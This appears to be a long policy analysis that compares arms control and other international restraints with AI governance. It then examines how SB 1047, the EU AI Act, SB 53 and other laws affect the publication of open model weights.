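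In 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 might have them by the 1970s. More than sixty years later, nine countries have them: the five recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, plus India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them.

The treaty was only one reason so few countries built nuclear weapons. Many never wanted them, and allies such as West Germany and Japan had less reason to build them because the United States had promised to defend them. The United States also pressed South Korea and Taiwan to abandon secret nuclear weapons work. The promises and pressure came from a powerful state rather than a world government, though the countries under pressure might not have seen much difference.

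Despite having joined the treaty, Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s. Inspectors missed it because they mostly visited sites that Iraq had declared, and the agency gained wider powers after the 1991 Gulf War exposed the programme. In North Korea, inspectors did find evidence of undeclared plutonium in 1992, but other countries couldn't make the government give it up. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. National governments still decide whether to use force to stop proliferation, as Israel and the United States did when they bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025.

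Efforts to control nuclear weapons failed most at limiting the great powers' arsenals. The world had roughly 40,000 nuclear warheads when countries began signing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, and about 70,000 by 1986. The number has since fallen to around 12,000, but China is adding to its arsenal, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons expired in February 2026.

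In the 1940s, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report rejected inspection of national atomic programmes as the main safeguard, but the world has relied on it since 1970. Inspection has stopped new countries from getting the bomb better than the report predicted. But the report sought security against atomic war between great powers, which inspections in Japan or Brazil can't provide. Einstein and Russell might add that eighty years without a nuclear war owes something to luck, and that every year still carries a risk. The record therefore refutes the claim that limiting the spread of the bomb required a world government, but it doesn't prove that sovereign states can avoid nuclear war indefinitely.

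### Chemical weapons, biological weapons and human embryos

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has 193 members and stronger inspection rules than the nuclear treaty. Any member can demand a surprise inspection of another, which has no right to refuse, though no member has yet done so. By July 2023, inspectors had confirmed that members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles, about 72,000 tonnes. But Syria joined in 2013, kept some of its weapons and used sarin again in 2017, and Russian agents used a nerve agent in England in 2018. Armies gave up these weapons partly because gas works poorly against soldiers with masks and protective suits.

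The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has almost as many members but no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped write it, then secretly built the largest germ weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of staff. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed. The United States rejected a draft inspection system in 2001, arguing that it wouldn't catch cheats and would expose commercial and defence secrets. A laboratory that grows bacteria for vaccines looks much like one that grows them for weapons, so inspectors would have a harder job than those who visit nuclear plants.

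Governments restrict human cloning and germline editing (changing genes that children inherit) mostly through national laws. The UN's 2005 declaration against human cloning isn't binding, and the Council of Europe's treaty rules bind only the countries that accept them. More than 70 countries prohibit heritable gene editing. When the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited twins in 2018, other scientists condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. The restrictions have held with little policing because few people want cloned or gene-edited children and a country gains almost nothing by allowing them. A violation also harms a few children rather than threatening the rest of the world.

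Other restraints end quickly, and *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* gives the moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments as an example. In July 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to suspend these experiments, which joined genes from different organisms, because they might create dangerous microbes. Scientists met at Asilomar in California the following February and agreed to resume most of the work under safety precautions. The US government issued guidelines in 1976, and American patients could buy insulin from genetically modified bacteria by the end of 1982. The moratorium ended when researchers settled on precautions they thought were good enough, unlike a pause that lasts until someone proves AI is safe.

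Matthew Barnett gives tax havens as an example of failed coordination. Countries can profit by setting lower taxes than others. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum tax of 15% for large multinational companies. The United States withdrew its support in January 2025, and a year later the other countries agreed to exempt American companies from the main parts of the scheme. Governments have made more progress against bank secrecy. Banks in over 100 countries now report foreigners' accounts to their tax authorities, though tax havens still offer low rates.

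### What decides whether control works

The table compares the cases on four points that explain much of the difference.

| Activity | Can outsiders see it? | Is a key input scarce? | Gain from breaking the rule | Who could do it | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear weapons | Tests, yes; plants, often | Yes, enriched uranium or plutonium | Large for a threatened country | Dozens of states | Nine armed states |
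| Chemical weapons | Large factories, yes | Partly, some ingredients | Small against a modern army | Most states and some groups | Declared stocks destroyed, occasional use |
| Biological weapons | Rarely | No | Doubtful, as germs are hard to aim | Many laboratories | One huge secret programme and some smaller ones |
| Cloning and germline editing | Usually only after a birth | Partly, skilled staff | Small | Many clinics | Very few known violations |
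| Low corporate taxes | Yes | No | Large for a small country | Any state | Havens persist |

No single column explains the results. Tax havens are easy to see, yet countries still can't get rid of them. Germ weapons are easy to hide, yet few governments seem to have built large arsenals, probably because they expected little benefit. The gain from breaking the rule appears to matter most, while visibility and scarce materials help governments control things that some countries badly want.

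AI is harder to classify because where it stands on each point may change. Large training runs are currently about as visible as nuclear plants, while research on better algorithms looks more like biology, where small teams do work that outsiders can't easily interpret. Nuclear inspection could therefore be a model for rules on the largest training runs, but not for rules against dangerous ideas.

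Advanced chips are AI's closest equivalent to enriched uranium, but the number needed for a model of a given ability keeps falling, while a bomb still needs kilograms of nuclear material. Nuclear technology also got easier, as centrifuges made enrichment plants smaller and easier to hide, and a Pakistani network sold the designs to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The Non-Proliferation Treaty survived, but a fall in cost as large as the one Matthew Barnett expects for AI would be much harder for a treaty to survive.

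The strongest reason to doubt the comparison is that a country could gain more from cheating on an AI agreement than on a nuclear one. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that a country with enough bombs to retaliate after an attack gains little from more, while there is no obvious point at which more AI stops being useful. AI was also already a major commercial technology when they wrote in 2021, whereas the economic value of atomic energy was unclear in the 1940s. However, a government can choose when to use a bomb. If leaders came to believe that nobody could control an advanced AI, they would have much less to gain from secretly building one than they had with the bomb, because it would endanger their own country too.

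Only a few companies train frontier AI models, fewer than the number of states that could build a nuclear bomb. But they are private companies in a worldwide market, and Zaidi and Dafoe think the barriers to entry are lower than they were for nuclear technology. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has been a partial success even with four nuclear-armed states outside it, whereas a single violator could defeat a ban on superintelligence.

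The nuclear treaty also benefits from a physical difference between permitted and forbidden products. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to about 3–5%, while bombs usually need about 90%, and an inspector can measure the difference. AI has no such measure, and the same model may write software for a bank and help someone attack one. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be more feasible for AI than a single powerful monopoly. The nuclear record supports this for rules that let AI companies continue most of their business, such as audits of large training runs. It gives less reason to think a moratorium is feasible, because countries that gave up nuclear weapons could still sell electricity from their reactors, while a moratorium would forbid the product that AI companies most want to sell.

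## How could a law stop developers from publishing model weights?

A law can stop developers from publishing weights without mentioning open models. A company can meet many ordinary duties, such as switching off a dangerous product or keeping track of customers, only while it controls what it has made, and a developer gives up that control when it publishes a model's weights. The effect of a law depends heavily on its wording. As introduced, California's SB 1047 could have made publishing the largest models practically impossible. The final version, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have allowed publication in most cases but kept developers responsible for some of what other people did with the weights.

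### Bans, deterrents and costs

A rule bans open release if developers can't lawfully publish the weights no matter how careful they are. It deters open release if publishing is lawful but exposes developers to losses they can't predict or limit. It only adds a cost if developers can pay a known sum, such as an auditor's fee, and then publish.

The same rule can deter some developers more than others. A $2 million audit would be a small expense for Meta, but a university laboratory might be unable to afford it. The effect also depends on what the developer gains by publishing. A company that sells access to a closed model earns more as more people use it, and can spend some of that income on insurance and lawyers. A developer that gives its weights away earns nothing directly from additional downloads, though each one slightly raises the chance that somebody will misuse the model. A liability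 rule could therefore make it irrational to release weights openly, even while selling access to a closed model remained profitable.

### How ordinary duties affect open release

Open developers have the most to fear from liability for what other people do with a model. Such liability usually deters them from publishing, because nobody knows how many people will misuse a model or what a court will award. Suppose someone removes the safeguards from a published model and uses it to attack a hospital's computers. If the law holds only the attacker liable, the developer can publish freely. If the developer must also pay, it has to do all its safety work before release. A closed developer faces the same rule but can still step in after release. Supporters of liability can reply that this difference justifies the rule, since a company choosing an irreversible form of release should take more care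 beforehand.

If a law requires developers to be able to shut down their models, its effect on open release depends almost entirely on which copies it covers. If it covers every copy, it bans open release, because developers can't delete copies that other people have downloaded. Building a remote off switch into the software that runs the model wouldn't solve this, because anyone with the weights can run them with other software. If the law covers only the copies that the developer runs itself, an open developer can comply by turning off its own servers.

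Some laws might require developers to identify or monitor users, which is easy for a company that hosts its own model. An open developer can ask people to fill in a form before downloading, as Meta did with Llama, but the first person to download the model can pass copies to anyone. A law that required developers to identify every user would therefore ban open release, while one that required only the form would add a little work. Legislators could instead place the requirement on companies that rent out computing power, which wouldn't prevent anyone from publishing weights.

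Rules about a model's output are also hard to apply to open models. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, opposed SB 1047 in Interconnects' *SB 1047, AI regulation, and unlikely allies for open models*, but favoured action against sexual deepfakes and a right to have personal data removed. A reader replied that such rules seemed impossible to enforce on someone who had the weights, and asked whether they would apply only to users. Applying them only to users would protect open developers, but the state would have to police far more people.

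Requiring approval before release is harder on open models than on closed ones, because the authority can't undo a mistaken approval once the weights are published. A cautious official would therefore probably demand stronger evidence that an open model is safe, even if the law treated both kinds alike. The requirement effectively bans the release of models that the authority rejects, and it adds delay and uncertainty for the rest.

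A law that requires developers to protect weights from theft or accidental leaks needn't stop them from publishing the weights deliberately. A law that also requires them to prevent misuse or dangerous modifications is harder to reconcile with publishing, because developers can't prevent either on other people's machines.

Export controls can have a similar effect. If a developer needs a licence to send weights to China, it can't put them on a public website, where people in China can download them. American export law avoids most of this problem because it generally doesn't cover software and information that anyone can obtain freely. In January 2025, the Commerce Department also exempted open models from a rule that required licences to export the weights of some large closed ones. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May.

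Paperwork, tests and audits cost roughly the same whether a model is open or closed, but a closed developer can recover the money from its customers. The cost would also multiply if the law applied to everyone who modified a model, since a popular open model can have more than 100,000 derivatives. Applying the law only above a high threshold removes most of this burden. If a developer has spent $100 million on computing, a $2 million audit adds only 2% to that amount. Lambert thought that liability for future derivatives would make organisations more wary of releasing weights than compliance costs would.

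### SB 1047 as introduced

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024 to prevent "critical harms," including mass-casualty weapons and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused at least $500 million in damage. As introduced, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (California Legislature, 2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and models that performed about as well as those. A small company that found a cheaper way to train a comparable model would therefore have had the same duties as Google.

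Before training, the developer had to decide whether it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have a hazardous capability, even after others modified it. If it could, it certified this under penalty of perjury and was exempt from most of the other duties. If it couldn't, it needed a safety protocol that provided "reasonable assurance" that it would neither produce a hazardous model nor enable anyone to make a hazardous derivative, or that its safeguards would be sufficient to prevent critical harm.

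An open developer would have struggled to give this assurance for a model with dangerous knowledge. Ladish's group had removed the safeguards from the largest Llama 2 model for about $200. A closed developer could refuse to let customers modify its model, or could check what they did with it.

The shutdown clause was broad and ambiguous. It defined a full shutdown as stopping the model, including all copies and derivatives, on every computer in the "custody, control, or possession of a person". If that person was the developer, the clause covered only machines the developer owned or rented. If it could be anyone, the developer had to be able to stop every downloaded copy, which would have banned open release. This duty applied only to models whose developers couldn't rule out hazardous capabilities, but those were the models legislators cared about.

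The bill as introduced also didn't say when a modified model became someone else's responsibility. Its definition of a derivative excluded only models trained entirely independently. A company could spend $50 million on fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new data, and the result would still count as a derivative of the original developer's model.

### What changed before the final vote

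Wiener and the legislature amended the bill several times. The table compares the introduced text with the enrolled text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which both houses passed and sent to the governor.

| Clause | Introduced, February 2024 | Enrolled, August 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations, or similar performance | More than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in computing |
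| Shutdown | All copies and derivatives held by "a person" | Training, and models and derivatives that the developer controls |
| When a fine-tuned model has a new responsible developer | No cut-off | At 3 × 10^25 operations and more than $10 million |
| Standard | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable care |
| False certification | Perjury | No perjury clause, but a ban on false or misleading statements |
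| Civil penalty | Up to 10% of development costs other than labour, then 30% for later violations; no harm needed | Up to 10% of computing costs, then 30%; only after harm or an imminent threat |
| Court orders | Could include deleting the weights, but only after harm or an imminent threat | Injunctions without that condition; deletion not mentioned |

The dollar threshold exempted most small developers from the bill. In June 2024, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) noted that the most advanced models had used only about a tenth of the computing needed to fall under the bill. Meta's largest open model that summer, Llama 3.1, took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, still below that threshold. SB 1047 would therefore have affected the next generation of open models but not existing ones.

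The shutdown clause took several attempts to fix. An intermediate version excluded models that people received under a standard, non-negotiated licence, as in most open releases. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that this wording was needlessly hard to interpret. The committee replaced it with a definition that excluded derivatives outside the developer's control. The new text counted unmodified copies as derivatives, so it also excluded ordinary downloads. The committee then assured open-source users that the models they downloaded wouldn't contain a kill switch.

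The rule on fine-tuning changed in a similar way. Under an earlier version, a model stopped being a derivative once someone had fine-tuned it with more than 25% of the computing used to train the original. The committee replaced the percentage with a fixed 3 × 10^25 operations. The two thresholds are close for an original trained with 10^26 operations. For one trained with 10^27, fine-tuning reaches the fixed threshold with only 3% of the original computing, so the original developer's responsibility ends much sooner.

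In August Wiener added the $10 million minimum, which no agency could change. According to the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, he also clarified that a person became responsible only by doing the full amount of fine-tuning alone. Without this, a small team might have become responsible by doing a little more fine-tuning on a model others had already fine-tuned heavily.

The change from reasonable assurance to reasonable care meant that a developer no longer had to show that its precautions would probably work, only that it had done what a careful developer would do. It might therefore have complied even if disaster followed. The enrolled text required courts to consider how good the developer's safety protocol was, whether the developer followed it, how it compared with those of similar developers, and how thoroughly the developer investigated the risks. Reasonable care is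 also the ordinary standard in negligence law, under which people in California could already sue careless companies. Some of the liability that critics feared from the bill may therefore have existed without it.

The committee's June draft would have required developers, starting in 2028, to get a certificate from an accredited auditor before releasing a covered model. This was a form of release approval, even though the auditor would have been a private firm. The enrolled text required only a yearly audit, and release didn't depend on the result.

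### Which criticisms the amendments answered

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), one of the loudest opponents of SB 1047, published an open letter saying that the bill would "stifle open-source AI", as Fortune (2024) reported. In July, Wiener (2024) wrote to the firm and to the start-up investor Y Combinator, denying that the bill would effectively ban open-source releases or send developers to prison for failing to anticipate harm. a16z (2024) replied in August that the bill would create "unnecessary and arbitrary obstacles for a competitive industry".

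Wiener was right that the bill would not have sent developers to prison for failing to foresee an attack. The perjury clause in the introduced text concerned false certification, and the enrolled text had no such clause. He was also right that the bill contained no general ban on open models. But the original shutdown clause could reasonably have alarmed a developer of open models, and Wiener's assurances were more convincing after he changed the text.

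Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, opposed the bill in a *Fortune* article that August, partly because she thought programmers would hesitate to build on a model that somebody could switch off under the shutdown duty. This was a strong objection to the broad reading of the February text. But by August the legislature had limited the duty to derivatives that the developer controlled, and the enrolled text applied the same limit to the original model.

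The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* objected that the certification rule, which a later version of the bill called a limited duty exemption, would require developers to guarantee that nobody could misuse their models. This overstated even the early text, which let a developer that couldn't certify its model as safe train it anyway if it accepted the other duties. The Chamber of Commerce objected, more convincingly, that developers had to judge whether a model was safe before it existed and anyone could test it. The committee agreed that this was confusing and removed the exemption.

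Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google Brain, objected to holding developers responsible for any misuse by other people. He compared a general model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender or a bomb, and argued that the law should regulate the uses. Any amendment that satisfied him would have removed the bill's main purpose. The comparison is good for most uses of AI, but it is weaker for a model that could give step-by-step help with a biological weapon, since few people would object to special rules for a motor that made bombs much easier to build.

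Liability for foreseeable misuse remained the main dispute. Wiener told reporters that a developer wouldn't be liable for a model that someone else had significantly fine-tuned, according to Transformer's *Wiener*. The final text protected the original developer only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations, which would cost about $30 million at the bill's ratio of $100 million to 10^26 operations. Someone who spent $200 on removing safeguards would fall far below that threshold, so the original developer could still be responsible for the result.

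The committee had recognised the problem in June, when it noted that OpenAI's models began to change their behaviour after fine-tuning on as few as 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes). GPT-4 had reportedly trained on 13 trillion tokens, 65 million times as many. Yet the developer was expected to guarantee that the model would stay safe after fine-tuning that used up to nearly a third of the computing used to train it. "It is not clear that this is possible," the committee wrote, and it let a state agency revise that threshold from 2027.

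The enrolled bill's definition of a derivative also seems to contain a drafting error. It included copies fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost that "exceeds" $10 million, which, read literally, left out the $200 modification. But elsewhere the bill required developers to test for the effects of later modifications, which it defined to include removing safeguards. A court might have had to decide which passage to follow.

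Other clauses limited the developer's liability. Only the state attorney general could enforce these duties in court. The bill didn't count harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, or harm that the model hadn't materially enabled. These exclusions resemble a test of marginal risk, the risk that publishing weights adds to what closed models and existing tools already make possible. But the bill was stricter, because a developer couldn't defend itself by showing that another covered model gave the same information.

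Some clauses were harder on open developers. The bill voided any contract term that shifted liability for a violation to users, so the disclaimers in a typical open-source licence would have given little protection. The developer also had to submit a compliance statement every year while the model remained available. For published weights, that could mean indefinitely, since other people might keep offering the file after the developer had taken it down.

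Most importantly, the enrolled text prohibited releasing a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that it or a derivative would cause or materially enable critical harm. The prohibition applied to every kind of release, but a dangerous model might have passed only if it was closed, because its developer could then keep safeguards in place. The bill could therefore have amounted to a ban on the open release of such models. It would have added costs and some legal uncertainty for large models without dangerous abilities.

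That uncertainty mattered more if developers couldn't tell what a court would consider reasonable. Democrats on the House Science Committee warned that the standards, benchmarks and evaluations the bill relied on were "significantly underdeveloped". This is a problem for every developer, but especially for open ones, because they have to predict before release what a court will later expect, while closed developers can add precautions when standards improve.

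Opponents feared Meta would respond to the bill by closing its models, leaving start-ups that couldn't afford to train their own with nothing to build on, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*. Meta could easily afford the maximum penalty for a first violation, which was $10 million for a model with $100 million of computing. But the bill set no limit on damages for a catastrophe, which could be far larger. So a company in Meta's position would have had to weigh a small chance of an enormous loss against the benefits of giving its model away.

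Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024), three organisations that publish or support open software, took a milder position than the venture capitalists. A week before the August amendments, they supported the aim of responsible development but asked for changes to avoid harming the open-source community. After the amendments, Russell Wald of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI told the Los Angeles Times (2024) that the changes still did little for academics and open-source developers. He was too dismissive of how the bill's shutdown and fine-tuning rules had changed over its whole history, but those changes didn't settle who would pay for the harm caused by cheap modifications.

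### Why Newsom vetoed the bill

In his veto message, which didn't mention open models, Newsom (2024) objected that SB 1047 selected models by their cost and computing power, even though smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He thought this could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the basic functions of a large system, regardless of whether it was used in a risky setting or with sensitive data.

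Newsom's written reasons for vetoing SB 1047 don't support the claim that he did it to save open-source AI. He was open to regulation, even by California alone. He agreed with Wiener that the state couldn't wait for a catastrophe, and he wanted rules based on better evidence about what AI systems could do. He also worried about curtailing innovation, and some of his advisers or allies may have had open models in mind. TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill* reported that he had asked Li, among others, to help the state develop workable safeguards.

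Governor Newsom's main objection to SB 1047, that it covered only the largest models, could lead to a law that was worse for open developers. Many of them publish small models, which the bill's high threshold excluded. A law that covered every potentially dangerous model regardless of size would reach more of these developers, unless it focused on how people used the models.

### What an economic model adds

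The debate over SB 1047 relied heavily on guesses about how companies would react. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) uses game theory to study how companies respond to rules that reward openness, such as the EU AI Act's exemptions for open-source models. In the paper's model, a company pays a penalty for staying closed, whereas SB 1047's critics feared the law would penalize openness.

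The model has two companies. A generalist owns a general-purpose AI model with performance α0. A specialist can fine-tune it for a particular trade and raise its performance to α1. The regulator announces a threshold θ, between 0 and 1, for how open an AI model must be to count as open source. The generalist then chooses its AI model's openness ω, where 1 means that everything is public without restrictions on use. If ω is below θ, the generalist pays a penalty p.

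Openness makes the specialist's work cheaper, so the specialist does more of it. Its best choice is

α1 = α0 + ω(1 − δ(1 − ω) − cω) / 2

δ is the generalist's bargained share of revenue from a closed model, and c is the cost of running the model per unit of performance. When ω is close to 0, the specialist adds almost nothing. When ω is 1 and c is 0.01, the specialist adds 0.495 to performance, which is enough to raise a weak model's performance (α0 = 0.1) almost sixfold but a stronger model's (α0 = 1) by only about half.

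The generalist gives up some sales when it opens the model, and also has to pay to prepare the release. In return it gains reputation, worth ε per unit of performance, and saves money on hosting. Qiu and colleagues find that the generalist keeps the model closed if

p < θ(δ + α0/α1 − ε − c)α1

The right-hand side is roughly what the generalist would lose by opening the model just enough to meet the threshold. A stricter threshold therefore needs a larger penalty to work. If the penalty is too small, the generalist pays it and keeps the model closed, and both companies end up poorer. If the penalty is harsh and the threshold is strict, the generalist may withdraw the model altogether.

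For weak models, Qiu and colleagues found that some combinations of penalty and threshold left both companies better off, because the specialist's improvements created more revenue to share. For stronger models, regulation could increase openness only by moving money from the generalist to the specialist. Even without regulation, the generalist tended to keep a strong model closed, since it could sell the model without the specialist's help. So if SB 1047 had become law and Meta had then closed its best models, the law might not have been the reason.

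Qiu and colleagues didn't study the reverse case, a penalty on models above the openness threshold, but the structure of their model suggests how developers might respond. A generalist with little to gain from openness would close its model in response to a small penalty. One that gained a lot, perhaps because free models attracted developers to its other products, would stay open despite a larger penalty. Others might stop just below the threshold, for example by letting customers fine-tune a model on the company's servers without giving them the weights.

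The model also leaves out much of what people disagreed about in California. It has only one generalist, so no competitor can publish an AI model to undercut a closed rival. It reduces openness to a single number, assumes that revenue rises in step with performance, and omits the harm an AI model might do. The values for reputation and costs were chosen to illustrate what could happen, not to estimate what any real company would do. The penalty is a fixed sum that the company knows in advance, so the model describes compliance costs better than the open-ended liability that worried open developers most.

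## What have the rules in force done to open models?

The AI laws in force in late 2026 do not forbid developers from publishing model weights. Several place lighter requirements on open developers than on closed ones, and companies have kept publishing large open models since the laws took effect. The clearest harm so far is that some developers have excluded European Union residents from their licences.

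The table shows what each rule requires of a developer that publishes its model weights. It includes two rules that take effect soon and one that the US government withdrew.

| Rule | When it applies | Duties for a developer that publishes weights | Special treatment of open models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, up to 10^25 operations | Since August 2025 | Copyright policy, public summary of training data | No technical documentation or EU representative, if the licence qualifies |
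| EU AI Act, above 10^25 operations | Since August 2025 | The above, plus full documentation, testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security | None |
| EU product liability | Products sold or supplied after 9 December 2026 | Compensation for harm from a defective product | Free open-source software is exempt outside commercial activity |
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Safety framework, transparency report, incident reports | None, but the security duty covers only unreleased weights |
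| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Much the same as in California | As in California |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Enacted in 2026, audits from 2028 | Much the same, plus a yearly audit | As in California |
| China's generative AI rules | Since August 2023 | Registration and a security assessment before offering a public service in China | None, but publishing weights abroad is not such a service |
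| US testing framework | Since August 2026, voluntary | None | Open models are excluded |
| US export rule on weights | Issued January 2025, dropped that May | None | Published weights were excluded |

### The European exemption

The EU AI Act has two levels of duties for general-purpose models. At the lower level, a developer must have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. It must also keep technical documentation, give information about the model to companies that build on it and, if based outside the EU, appoint a representative there.

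Developers of free and open-source models have only the two duties about copyright and training data. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that an open release already provides much of the transparency the documents are meant to provide. But an open release doesn't usually reveal the training data, so the exemption leaves those two duties in place.

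Many small developers have no duties. The Commission normally counts a model as general-purpose only if it can generate language, images or video and took more than 10^23 operations to train. If 10^26 operations cost about $100 million, 10^23 cost about $100,000. People who modify someone else's model take on duties only if they use more than a third of the computing that went into the original, so nearly all derivatives on Hugging Face fall outside the Act's rules for model providers.

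To qualify for the exemption, a developer must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model without paying. A licence does not qualify if it allows only research or requires large companies to ask for a separate licence. Meta's Llama licence requires this of companies with more than 700 million monthly users. A developer may forbid uses that would seriously endanger public safety, as long as the restriction is proportionate. It may also check who is downloading the model, but may not discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin.

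The Commission defines charging money broadly. A developer loses the exemption if people can reach the model only through a website that charges for access or shows paid advertisements. Collecting personal data in exchange for a download also counts, unless the developer uses the data only to keep the model secure. But a company can publish its weights for free and sell optional support or a premium version, as several open developers do.

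### Why the exemption stops at systemic risk

The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk, and its developer has the same duties whether the model is open or closed. *Recital 104* states that a model's transparency is not a sufficient reason to exempt its developer from these duties. Openness can replace some paperwork, but it doesn't make a dangerous model safer, because anyone can examine the published weights, including someone who wants the model's help to build a weapon.

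Legislators also had a practical reason to involve regulators early. The Act's preamble, reprinted in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, says compliance measures may be harder to apply after an open release. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will cross the threshold, even if training hasn't finished.

None of the duties for systemic-risk models forbids publishing the weights. The duty to protect a model from theft could have conflicted with publication, because anyone can download published weights. The EU's voluntary code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act, avoids this conflict by applying the security measures only until the developer publishes the weights.

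Two other parts of the Act are harder on open developers. A company must reduce a model's serious risks, which for an open model must include the risk that someone will remove the safeguards. The Commission can also order a developer to recall a model from the market, but the developer can't retrieve copies people have already downloaded. For a model with dangerous abilities, these rules could make an open release very difficult to justify, as the final text of SB 1047 would have done.

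Few open models had reached the threshold by the end of 2025. A common way to estimate training compute is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and D is the number of training tokens. The table shows the formula's results for five open-weight models, based on figures their developers published.

| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Estimated training compute |
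| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta, 2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| DeepSeek V3 (2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Qwen3 235B (Alibaba, 2025) | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 4.8 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot, 2025) | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 |
| Apertus 70B (Swiss universities, 2025) | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 |

Only Llama 3.1 is above the threshold of 10^25 training operations. The Chinese models, such as the trillion-parameter Kimi K2, take less computing to train because they use only a small part of the network for each token. The Act's stricter rules therefore didn't apply to some of the most influential open models of 2025. This may not last, since about three times as much computing would put most of these models over the threshold. The Commission can raise it, but if it doesn't, the exemption will cover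 a shrinking share of the best open models.

### Who pays when open software causes harm

The EU's new product liability directive treats software, including AI, as a product. A person who suffers injury, damage to private property or loss of personal data because of a defective product can claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was careless. The directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

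Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for any defects, but the volunteers who wrote it are not. This clearly protects a university or a hobbyist who publishes weights.

A company like Meta or Alibaba is in a less certain position, because a court could see a free model as commercial if the company published it to attract customers to its other products. A licence that restricts use might also not count as open-source. Even then, a victim would have to show that the model was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect. It is hard to predict how a court would apply that test to a model whose safeguards a stranger had removed. This kind of uncertainty was what open developers feared most about SB 1047. The directive puts no cap on damages,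 but it doesn't cover businesses' losses, so a hospital couldn't use it to recover the cost of a cyberattack.

### Three American state laws

*California SB 53* (2025), the state's second attempt at a frontier AI law, was much easier on open developers than SB 1047. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It has no shutdown duty, and it doesn't make developers responsible for models other people derive from theirs.

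Under the law, deploying a model includes making it available for others to modify or copy, so publishing weights counts as deployment. The developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases the weights, as it would for a closed model. Large developers must also describe how they protect weights from theft, but only weights they haven't released.

SB 53 could still stop a company from publishing a particular model. Large developers must follow their own safety frameworks, so a company that had promised not to release models above some level of risk could face a penalty for releasing one. As with SB 1047, it would also do little to help a developer's case if another AI model already provided the same information.

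New York's RAISE Act was stricter when the legislature passed it in June 2025. That version would have prohibited large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also covered some cheaper models made by distillation (training one model on the output of another). Both clauses could have affected open releases, the first for the same reasons as the similar clause in SB 1047.

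Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law that December on the condition that the legislature amend it, and signed the new version on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amendments dropped both clauses. The replacement bill, the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has definitions of a frontier model and of deployment that match California's. New York developers will have 72 hours to report a serious incident, instead of California's 15 days.

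Illinois followed the same template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the law's security duty also concerns unreleased weights. The main addition is a yearly independent audit of whether a large developer follows its framework. The audits start in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. They are a cost rather than a deterrent, since only companies with hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue must pay for them.

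These laws have had little chance to affect open releases, because no developer is known to have published the weights of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations by the end of 2025. A later law could cover smaller companies' models and models behind the frontier, many of which would be open. California's legislature wrote in SB 53 that such models might one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

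### The American testing framework

In June 2026, President Trump ordered officials to create a voluntary programme for testing advanced models before release. The White House explained the programme to companies on 4 August but did not publish the text, so most of what is known comes from people who attended or received briefings.

The framework covers only closed-source models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). A participating company gives the government up to 30 days to review a model, during which it must limit its employees' access and log who uses the model. The framework expressly avoids restricting open models after their release. Trump's order had not made this distinction explicit, according to an analysis from Fudan University.

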